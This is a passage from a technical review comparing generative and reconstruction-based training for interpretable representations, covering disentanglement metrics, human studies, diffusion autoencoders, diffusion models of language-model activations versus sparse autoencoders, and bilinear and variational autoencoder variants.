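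On MNIST, the researchers excluded anyone who failed to match a single target. They kept 42% of the people who tried an autoencoder with ten latent variables, compared with 88% for a labelled β-TCVAE of the same size. The remaining participants matched 35% of the targets with the autoencoder and 71% with the β-TCVAE. If we count everyone excluded as having matched none, these rates fall to about 15% and 62%. The researchers applied the same rule to the networks with five variables, so the nearly equal rates for the autoencoder and the VAE may hide a difference in how many people matched no targets.

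Ten students also did the MNIST task while thinking aloud, using the autoencoder and both kinds of β-TCVAE. None found the autoencoder comprehensible. When the networks had five latent variables, only about 20% of the students could label any given variable of the autoencoder, while every student could label at least one variable in each β-TCVAE. Several independently gave the labelled β-TCVAE's variables similar names, such as "rotation" and "thickness". The study did not include the ordinary VAE.

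A simpler test gave misleading results. Workers looked at fixed examples and judged whether a hidden latent variable was low, medium or high. On Sinelines, they were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder and 65% for the true factors. The autoencoder's examples of "high" and "low" were sometimes so uniform that people could match pictures without understanding the variable. One of the true factors is phase, and a sine wave looks almost the same at the lowest and highest phase, so even someone who understood phase would struggle to tell them apart.

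### Scoring a code against known factors

Most researchers score latent codes without asking people. One common metric is the *mutual information gap* (MIG), which checks whether each known factor is concentrated in one latent variable. For $K$ factors $s_k$ with entropies $H(s_k)$, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) gives it as

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I_k^{(1)} - I_k^{(2)}}{H(s_k)}$$

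Here $I_k^{(1)}$ is the mutual information between factor $k$ and the latent variable most informative about it, and $I_k^{(2)}$ is the same quantity for the second most informative variable.

In the two-stroke example, each stroke is present half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. In the mixed code, $b_1$ is proportional to the sum of the strokes. Half the time, both strokes are present or both are absent, and we can tell which from $b_1$. The rest of the time, only one stroke is present and $b_1$ is the same whichever it is, so $b_1$ carries 0.5 bits about the first stroke. The difference $b_2$ also carries 0.5 bits, so the gap is zero.

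| Code | Bits about stroke 1, by variable | Bits about stroke 2, by variable | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate strokes $(s_1, s_2)$ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Sum and difference $(b_1, b_2)$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| First stroke, and whether exactly one is present $(c_1, c_2)$ | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| First stroke stored twice $(s_1, s_1, s_2)$ | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 |

The last two codes have the same score, but a person would find the duplicated one much easier to read. Each of its variables stands for a single stroke. Another metric, *DCI disentanglement*, measures whether each latent variable helps to predict only one factor, and would give the duplicated code a perfect score. The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of real networks. *A Sober Look* shows two networks whose variables look about equally well separated when changed one at a time. Their MIG scores were 0.66 and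 0.33, but their DCI scores were 0.77 and 0.94.

Some factors don't fit naturally into one variable. *Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex* (2025) argues that an object's category or its rotation in three dimensions usually needs several variables. Even an angle in a flat image is easier to store as a sine and a cosine, because a single number would have to jump when the angle passes from 360 degrees to 0. If all angles are equally common, the sine and cosine are equally informative, so the MIG for that factor is zero.

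On the synthetic data, the metrics ranked Ross and colleagues' networks in the same order as people did, but with very different gaps between the networks. On dSprites, the autoencoder and the VAE had MIG scores of 0.03 and 0.09, both near the bottom of the scale, while people matched more than three times as many targets with the VAE. Neither metric can score the MNIST networks, because nobody knows the true factors behind handwritten digits.

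### How much depends on the random seed

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 networks to test what their impossibility theorem meant in practice. They used six methods at six regularisation strengths on seven data sets, with 50 random seeds for each combination. All the networks had the same convolutional architecture and ten latent variables.

On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores within a data set. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one, and no method was consistently best.

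All six methods were variants of the VAE, so these percentages do not compare generation with reconstruction. But they affect how we should read Ross and colleagues' results, which seem to come from one trained copy of each network. Testing 15 people on one copy gives a fair idea of how readable that copy is, but it doesn't show how much another copy would differ. A difference between one autoencoder and one VAE may therefore be partly due to their random seeds.

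Locatello and colleagues also checked whether any measure that does not require labels, including reconstruction error and the VAE's lower bound on the log probability of the data, could identify the well-disentangled networks. They found some correlations but no consistent pattern. If modelling the data better generally made latent variables more readable, as the generative hypothesis suggests, networks with a higher bound should have tended to score higher on disentanglement. The test is imperfect because several of the methods give up some fit to the data to make the variables more independent.

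The penalties usually made the noisy codes less correlated, as intended. But researchers normally treat the encoder's means as the code, and these often became more correlated as regularisation increased. For example, suppose two latent variables have the same mean for any given image, this mean varies across images with a variance of 0.01, and each variable has independent noise with a variance of 0.99. The correlation between the noisy variables is only 0.01, but the correlation between their means is 1.

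### Diffusion decoders with a latent code

VAEs often produce blurred images, so they may be a weak test of what generation can do. Diffusion models produce much better images but have no compact latent code, and *DiffSDA* (2025) notes that their design does not aim at meaningful representations. A *diffusion autoencoder* adds an encoder whose code guides the denoiser. In DiffAE, one example, the code rescales the denoiser's internal activations. *DiffUE* (2026) describes this code as 512 numbers for the image's overall content, with a separate noise-like code for local detail.

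Lyo, Simoncelli and Savin (2025), in *Disentangled Representations via Score-Based Variational Autoencoders*, combined a diffusion decoder with the code of a VAE. Their model, SAMI, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lambda_t\,\|\epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x_t, z)\|^2\right] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

The first term is the error in estimating the noise $\epsilon$ in a noisy image $x_t$ with the help of the code $z$, and $\lambda_t$ weights each noise level. The second is the usual VAE penalty. To use the code, SAMI relies on Bayes' rule:

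$$\nabla \log p(x_t \mid z) = \nabla \log p(x_t) + \nabla \log p(z \mid x_t)$$

The first term on the right is the score, which an ordinary denoiser supplies. The second comes from the encoder and moves the image towards others whose code resembles $z$.

Lyo and colleagues trained SAMI on 60,000 photographs of celebrities' faces and judged its 256 latent variables in three ways. First, they changed individual variables and saw effects on the faces such as smiling or a change in lighting. Second, they tested how many variables a linear classifier needed to predict labelled attributes, and it needed fewer with SAMI than with DiffAE. Third, they computed Total AUROC Difference (TAD), which is higher when single variables detect single attributes. None of these tests used independent viewers.

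| Network | TAD | Attributes captured | Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.042 | 1.0 | 90.4 |
| VAE | 0.000 | 0.0 | 94.3 |
| β-VAE | 0.088 | 1.6 | 99.8 |
| DiffAE | 0.155 | 2.0 | 22.7 |
| SAMI | 0.583 | 3.0 | 16.3 |

The two diffusion models drew the most realistic faces and had the highest TAD scores, as the generative hypothesis predicts. But the VAE is also generative, and it scored below the plain autoencoder. The diffusion models also differed from the others in architecture. SAMI differed from DiffAE in its KL penalty and its use of the code. Even SAMI captured only three of the 40 labelled attributes, and its score has no reported spread across training runs.

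SAMI did much worse on dSprites, with a DCI score of 0.117. Ross and colleagues' plain autoencoder scored 0.14 on the same data, although the two groups may have calculated the metric differently. Lyo and colleagues point out that SAMI suits images with features at many scales, while most of the variation in dSprites is within a narrow range of scales.

Their theory explains why scale matters. They prove that SAMI separates features if each one disappears at a different noise level and the encoder has the diagonal posterior that gives ordinary VAEs their preferred axes. Diffusion training helps because it trains the model at every noise level. The proof does not cover two strokes of the same size and darkness, because they would disappear together. Increasing the weight of the KL penalty also separated the variables better, until the code stopped carrying information.

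A label for one of SAMI's variables may be accurate for only some faces. Lyo and colleagues found that changing a variable had an interpretable effect near a given face, but the effect generally differed elsewhere in the latent space. They derived a test to find variables that have the same effect everywhere. The variables that scored highest encoded only pixel noise, but most of the others the test identified were interpretable, including some that controlled lighting.

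### From the latent code to the hidden units

Most interpretability research looks at the units inside a network, and a score for the latent code gives little information about them. Ross and colleagues' benchmark decoder for dSprites has a perfect MIG because its inputs are the true factors. It would keep that score however disorganised its hidden units became during training. The trained skull network in the Picbreeder comparison does have disorganised units, even though its inputs are simple coordinates.

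SAMI shows the same separation in a diffusion model. In one experiment, Lyo and colleagues froze the weights of an existing denoiser and trained only a new encoder to guide it. The resulting code could control features such as facial expression and lighting. Because the denoiser was frozen, any improvement in the code's readability came without a change in how the denoiser worked internally.

A network can also have interpretable units despite a poor latent code. The random input to Bau and colleagues' living-room generator could score badly on every disentanglement metric, even though some of the network's units matched sofas.

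Researchers could calculate MIG for a hidden layer, because it needs only activations and known factors. But MIG would penalise a layer in which several units represent different kinds of sofa. The slider task would also need changes, because a layer can have hundreds of units. Ross and colleagues expect that many sliders would overwhelm people and suggest testing variables in smaller groups.

*CASL* (2026) trains an SAE on the hidden activations of a diffusion model, uses labelled examples to find combinations of SAE features that match human concepts, and then changes the activations to check the effect on the image. This can show that a concept is present in the network and influences the output. But because the labels determine which features the researchers examine, the method does not measure how many of the network's features a person could understand.

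## Generative models and sparse autoencoders on language-model activations

None of the studies of image generators compared hidden units learned by generation with features learned by reconstruction. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, but with the internal activations of language models instead of images. They trained diffusion models on these activations and tested how well a single unit could identify a concept such as baseball. On average, the diffusion units did better than sparse autoencoder features. However, the networks also differed in depth, size and origin, so the training objective is only one possible explanation.

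### A diffusion model of activations

A language model splits text into *tokens*, words or pieces of words, and computes a vector of activations for each one. Researchers call this vector the *residual stream* because each layer adds its output to what earlier layers computed. Luo and colleagues ran web pages through two Llama language models, with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and recorded each model's residual stream at a middle layer for a billion tokens.

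For each recorded activation $z_0$, training draws Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

A network $u$ receives $z_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict $\epsilon - z_0$ by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|u(z_t, t) - (\epsilon - z_0)\|^2$$

This method, *flow matching*, is a form of denoising. Since $\epsilon - z_0$ equals $(z_t - z_0)/t$, the best prediction is

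$$\frac{z_t - \mathbb{E}[z_0 \mid z_t]}{t}$$

which depends on the same average of plausible clean inputs as the best image denoiser. Generation runs from pure noise at $t = 1$ down to $t = 0$, as in an image diffusion model.

The network is a stack of blocks modelled on Llama's feedforward layers, which process each token separately. A unit in one of these blocks multiplies two weighted sums of the block's input $h$:

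$$\phi_i(h) = \text{SiLU}(a_i^\top h)\,(b_i^\top h), \qquad \text{SiLU}(v) = \frac{v}{1 + e^{-v}}$$

The noise level also rescales the first sum. The largest diffusion model for Llama 1B had 24 blocks, 196,608 units and 3.3 billion parameters, making it larger than the language model whose activations it modelled. Luo and colleagues read the units by adding a little noise to a real activation ($t = 0.1$), because the network had learned from noisy inputs, and running the network once.

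The diffusion models learned to generate activations similar to real ones. For Llama 1B, the Fréchet distance between real activations and those generated by the largest diffusion model was 0.53. The distance was 0.22 between two samples of real activations, and 1.99 between real activations and an SAE's reconstructions of them. The Llama 8B diffusion model also reconstructed well. When the researchers mixed activations half and half with noise, denoised them and put them back into Llama, its prediction loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for an SAE's reconstructions. This comparison was not equal, because the noised activations and the SAE's sparse code may have kept different amounts of information about the originals.

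### Probing with one feature

*One-feature probing* tests whether a concept can be read from a single feature. Luo and colleagues used 113 yes/no tasks from an earlier study of SAEs, on subjects such as geography, biology and public figures. For each task, they recorded activations at the last token of each text and shortlisted the 512 features whose average activity differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. They fitted a logistic regression to each feature alone and chose the best feature on validation data. They then scored that feature by its *AUC* on new examples, which is the probability that a random "yes" example scores higher than a random "no" example, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

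They did the same with SAE features, the individual numbers in the residual stream, and the neurons of Llama's feedforward layers. They also trained probes that could each use all the features of one kind.

| Language model | Features | Number available | AUC, one feature | AUC, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | SAE | 16,384 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Llama 1B | Residual stream | 2,048 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
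| Llama 1B | Llama's neurons | 8,192 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Llama 1B | Diffusion units | 196,608 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Llama 8B | SAE | 131,072 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Llama 8B | Residual stream | 4,096 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Llama 8B | Llama's neurons | 14,336 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Llama 8B | Diffusion units | 98,304 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The diffusion units led when the probe could use only one feature, but not when it could use them all. This makes sense because the units receive only a noisy copy of the activation and cannot add information to it, though they can make a concept easier to find in a single unit.

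One-feature scores also rose as the diffusion loss fell, across models of 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters and different amounts of training. The trend was clearest when the researchers mixed the activations with noise in equal parts before reading the units. The generative hypothesis predicts this relationship, which Locatello and colleagues did not find consistently among VAEs. But lower loss came with more computation, which might also have improved a reconstruction network.

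### Other explanations for the gap

Llama's own neurons also outperform the SAE features, by 0.09 for Llama 1B and 0.06 for Llama 8B, compared with 0.14 and 0.11 for the diffusion units. More than half of the diffusion units' advantage over SAE features is therefore already present in Llama's neurons, which suggests that the SAEs were a weak baseline. This is not evidence against generative training in general, because Llama's own training objective, next-token prediction, is generative. The 95% confidence intervals for diffusion units and Llama's neurons overlap slightly for both models, although a paired comparison across the 113 tasks might separate them more clearly.

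Architecture could explain some of the remaining difference. Suppose two activations $z_1$ and $z_2$ are each 1 or −1, and a concept is present when they are equal. The unit $\text{SiLU}(z_1)\,z_2$ is positive when they match and negative when they differ, so its AUC is 1. A standard SAE feature applies a threshold to a single weighted sum. It can respond to only (1, 1) or only (−1, −1), but it can't respond to both without also responding to a mismatched pair, so its AUC is at most 0.75. The first unit's advantage comes from the multiplication, regardless of the training objective. A diffusion model with many blocks can detect far more complicated combinations than this.

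The diffusion models also had far more parameters than the SAEs: 3.3 billion compared with about 0.1 billion for Llama 1B, and 3.4 billion compared with 1.0 billion for Llama 8B. Other groups had trained both SAEs, so their training was not matched to that of the diffusion models. The number of available features is less likely to explain the difference in performance, because the Llama 8B diffusion model outperformed the SAE despite having fewer features.

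Luo and colleagues did not train an equally deep autoencoder, which would need a bottleneck or a sparsity penalty to stop it from copying its input. A diffusion model that removed noise at only one level would also be a useful comparison, because it would show whether the benefit requires a full generative model or only denoising.

The AUC itself puts narrow features at a disadvantage. If a feature is active for a fraction $p$ of the "yes" examples and for none of the "no" examples, its AUC is

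$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2}$$

If an SAE has ten separate features for ten equally common sports, each feature scores only 0.55 at detecting sport in general, even if its meaning is perfectly clear. A single unit active for all ten sports would score 1. A feature may therefore score low because it is more specific than the task rather than because it is harder to understand.

### What a probe cannot tell us about a unit

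The lay summary of *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes the diffusion model as holding "cleaner versions" of Llama's signals. The probing results show that many concepts can be read from single units, but not that those units respond to only one concept. For example, a unit that responded to both baseball and cooking could score perfectly on a baseball task if none of the test examples were about cooking.

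Luo and colleagues searched about 16,000 short web texts and showed the three that activated a given unit most. The three texts for a unit with an AUC of 0.99 on baseball all concerned baseball, while those for a unit with an AUC of 0.74 on contradiction all contained the word "but". One of these described the city of Surat as known for polishing diamonds but having other attractions, which is a contrast, not a contradiction. The label may therefore be wrong, but three texts are too few to tell. The texts also come only from the top of the unit's activation range, where Zimmermann and colleagues found image units easiest to understand.

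Luo and colleagues did not ask people to predict when the units would be active, or change individual units to see what happened. They did edit Llama's activations, using directions from SAEs and other methods, and then used the diffusion model to make the edited activations more realistic. This made Llama's text more fluent for the same strength of effect, which is evidence that the diffusion model as a whole is useful, but does not test what its units mean. They also report no probing scores for an untrained diffusion model. This control matters because Heap and colleagues obtained accurate descriptions for SAE features even of random language models.

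### A test on protein models

No direct replication on language models appears to have been published. The closest is *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (Hinjos and Urcelay, 2026), which applies the method to ESM-2, a family of models trained on protein sequences. It compares 24-block diffusion models with existing SAEs on the versions of ESM-2 with 8 million and 650 million parameters.

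They probed for 110 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins with annotated parts, and for ten numerical properties of whole proteins, such as electric charge. For each concept, the "yes" and "no" examples came from the same proteins, so a unit that only distinguished one protein from another would not score well. The table gives the average AUC for concepts and the average rank correlation for properties, both measured using one feature at a time.

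| Features | Concepts, 8M | Concepts, 650M | Properties, 8M | Properties, 650M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion units | 0.903 | 0.932 | 0.669 | 0.555 |
| SAE | 0.845 | 0.872 | 0.602 | 0.569 |
| ESM-2's neurons | 0.877 | 0.850 | 0.563 | 0.373 |
| Residual stream | 0.833 | 0.872 | 0.478 | 0.373 |

The diffusion units again identified concepts best, and paired tests confirmed their lead over every alternative. They beat the SAE on 104 of the 110 concepts in the smaller model and 105 in the larger one. On numerical properties, however, the larger model's SAE did about as well as the diffusion units. Unlike the SAEs for Llama, it also beat its model's own neurons on both kinds of task.

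Hinjos and Urcelay then tested whether the diffusion units captured any information that the SAEs lacked. A weighted sum of SAE features explained about three quarters of the variance in a typical winning unit. Probes that could use up to 20 SAE features matched the winning unit on 94 of the 104 concepts in the smaller model and 101 of the 105 in the larger one. On the remaining concepts, the differences were mostly small. They conclude that the diffusion models mainly concentrate information that the SAEs spread over several features.

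Concentration helps someone find a known concept, but it does not make a unit more interpretable in every respect, because each of the several SAE features might represent a recognisable part or subtype of the concept. The study also shares the main weakness of the Llama comparison, since it used deep diffusion models and shallow SAEs. Hinjos and Urcelay leave setting a diffusion unit to a chosen value for future work, so the effect of doing this on proteins is also untested.

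### Accurate reconstruction without the true features

Nobody knows the true features of Llama's activations, if there is a single correct set. Researchers can instead build synthetic data from known features and check whether a network recovers them. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) did this using 256 random directions in a 64-dimensional space as the features. Each example was a weighted sum of the active features, about eight on average in the simplest version. In other versions, some features could be active only when a partner was also active.

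Plascencia trained 200 SAEs, 20 from different starting weights in each of ten settings. Each SAE minimised squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the code's values. Full recovery required each true feature to have its own learned direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. All 200 SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none achieved full recovery. Only 215 of the 51,200 possible matches reached 0.95, and the typical similarity between a true feature and the nearest learned direction was between 0.47 and 0.73.

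Longer training made little difference. In the setting with the highest typical similarity, doubling the number of updates raised it only from 0.727 to 0.729. In another setting, doubling the number of SAE features raised the share of recovered features from 0.1% to 3.6%. Plascencia also trained 3,300 SAEs by the more common method of updating the weights on small batches of data. None recovered the full set, although a third had too few features to do so.

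These networks' codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones, with at least 75 features active on average. Since each example had only 64 dimensions, the networks could easily reconstruct it from the wrong features. This is a milder version of the copying problem in plain autoencoders. The result may not apply to *Top-K* SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of features active. Luo and colleagues used a Top-K SAE for Llama 1B in their comparison.

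Plascencia tested only one random set of true features and one simple SAE design, and cites theoretical arguments that such features can be recovered in principle. The study shows that low reconstruction error is poor evidence of having found the right features, but it did not include a diffusion model, so it does not show that generative training would have done better.

### Bilinear autoencoders

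Some recent work has changed what an autoencoder reconstructs. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, trained networks to reconstruct every product of two activations instead of the activations themselves. Each feature is a quadratic function of the activation vector $x$:

$$f_i = x^\top W_i x = \sum_j \lambda_{ij}\,(v_{ij}^\top x)^2$$

The eigenvectors $v_{ij}$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_{ij}$ of $W_i$ describe the feature exactly, as they did in Pearce and colleagues' digit classifiers.

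An activation vector with 1,000 entries has a million products, too many to reconstruct one by one during training. The method avoids this by expanding the squared error. If the rows of $B$ hold the weights of the features and $f$ holds their values, the error is

$$f^\top (BB^\top) f - 2 f^\top f + \|x\|^4$$

All three terms can be calculated without writing out the million products. The network has more features than activations but far fewer than products, so it cannot simply copy its target.

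Quadratic features suit concepts that occupy a curved region. If the activations for a concept lie on a circle, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ has the same value at every point, while a standard SAE feature can pick out only an arc. Dooms and Gauderis found one feature for which the first digits of years formed an off-centre circle, and another for which uses of the word "new" formed a triangle.

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, applied the method to Qwen 3.5, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. They compared features built from a single squared projection with *composite* features, which combine a few such projections. Composite features reconstructed the activations better in every layer they tested, and five dimensions were enough to describe most of them well. Unrestricted quadratic features reconstructed the activations better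 still, but most of them used many dimensions, which made them harder to analyse.

The examples are promising. One feature activated on mentions of years, and another placed the word "drug" among coffee, smoking and alcohol. The researchers hand-picked the examples in their main figure, but also published random ones and an interactive viewer. They have not yet tested the features with probes or by changing them inside the language model.

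When Dooms and colleagues compared autoencoders with different sparsity penalties, individual features agreed by only 15–50%, but the spaces the features covered together agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Reconstruction therefore constrained the space much more than it constrained the individual features, as in a linear autoencoder. Luo and colleagues do not report whether diffusion models trained from different starting weights learn the same units, so we cannot say whether generative training is more consistent.

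### Adding a prior to a sparse autoencoder

Adding a VAE's noise and KL penalty to an SAE should be a more controlled test, because the rest of the network can stay the same. In *From Organized Shelves to Layered Catalogs*, Li, Panteleev and colleagues (2025) tried a standard normal prior in a *crosscoder*, here a network that encodes one layer of the language model GPT-2 and predicts the next. With an ordinary sparsity penalty, the crosscoder explained 94% of the variance, and its features were active for 7% of inputs on average. With the normal prior, it explained 69% of the variance and its features were active for 87% of inputs, so the code was both less accurate and much less sparse.

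The researchers blame the prior's rotational symmetry. They also tried a penalty that encouraged related features to have similar activity, using a graph of similarities between sentences. This version explained 93% of the variance without a separate sparsity penalty. But overall it was no better than the ordinary crosscoder at preserving the similarities in the graph, and 85% of its features were never active.

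Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, found that some "variational" SAEs are hardly variational at all. Public versions fix every standard deviation at 1 and then skip the random sampling. For a code with means $\mu$, the KL penalty becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu\|^2$$

This is an ordinary penalty on large activations. When Baker and Li matched five implementation details, they could not detect a difference between this network and a Top-K SAE with the same penalty. The penalty spread activity more evenly across features, but it lowered the variance explained from 90% to 85%.

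They then turned the sampling on and let the network learn its standard deviations, hoping that the noise would remove fine distinctions and lead to more general features. But the variance explained fell to 33%. Removing the KL penalty raised it only to 35%, so the noise caused most of the drop.

The failure occurred because the network added noise before selecting its 256 most active features from a total of 2,048. In a trained SAE without noise, the last feature selected and the first one rejected typically differed in activation by only 0.0001, so even slight noise could swap them. Two runs of the noisy network on the same token shared roughly 50 of the 256 selected features, compared with 32 expected from random selection. This failure is little evidence against generative objectives in general, because a different design could select the features before adding noise.

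Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, report better results from a hybrid that does not use Top-K selection. A VAE can ignore a latent variable by filling it with noise, but its decoder must then give that variable a weight of zero, which switches it off for every input. Their model, VAEase, instead multiplies each noisy variable by a factor that depends on its standard deviation:

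$$\tilde{z}_j = (1 - \sigma_j)\,z_j$$

In VAEase, a variable with a standard deviation near 1 contributes almost nothing, while one with a standard deviation near 0 passes through almost unchanged. Different inputs can therefore use different variables, as in an SAE. Lu and colleagues report that VAEase produced sparser codes than SAEs and VAEs of equal capacity, without increasing reconstruction error, on data that included images and language-model activations.

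VAEase is only limited evidence for the generative hypothesis. Its decoder needs standard deviations that the encoder calculates from a real input, so drawing a code from the prior is not enough to generate new data. Lu and colleagues say that the work is not directly about generative modelling. The benefit seems to come from the noise and the KL penalty, as the rival view would predict. The researchers also measured how few variables were active rather than whether people could understand them.
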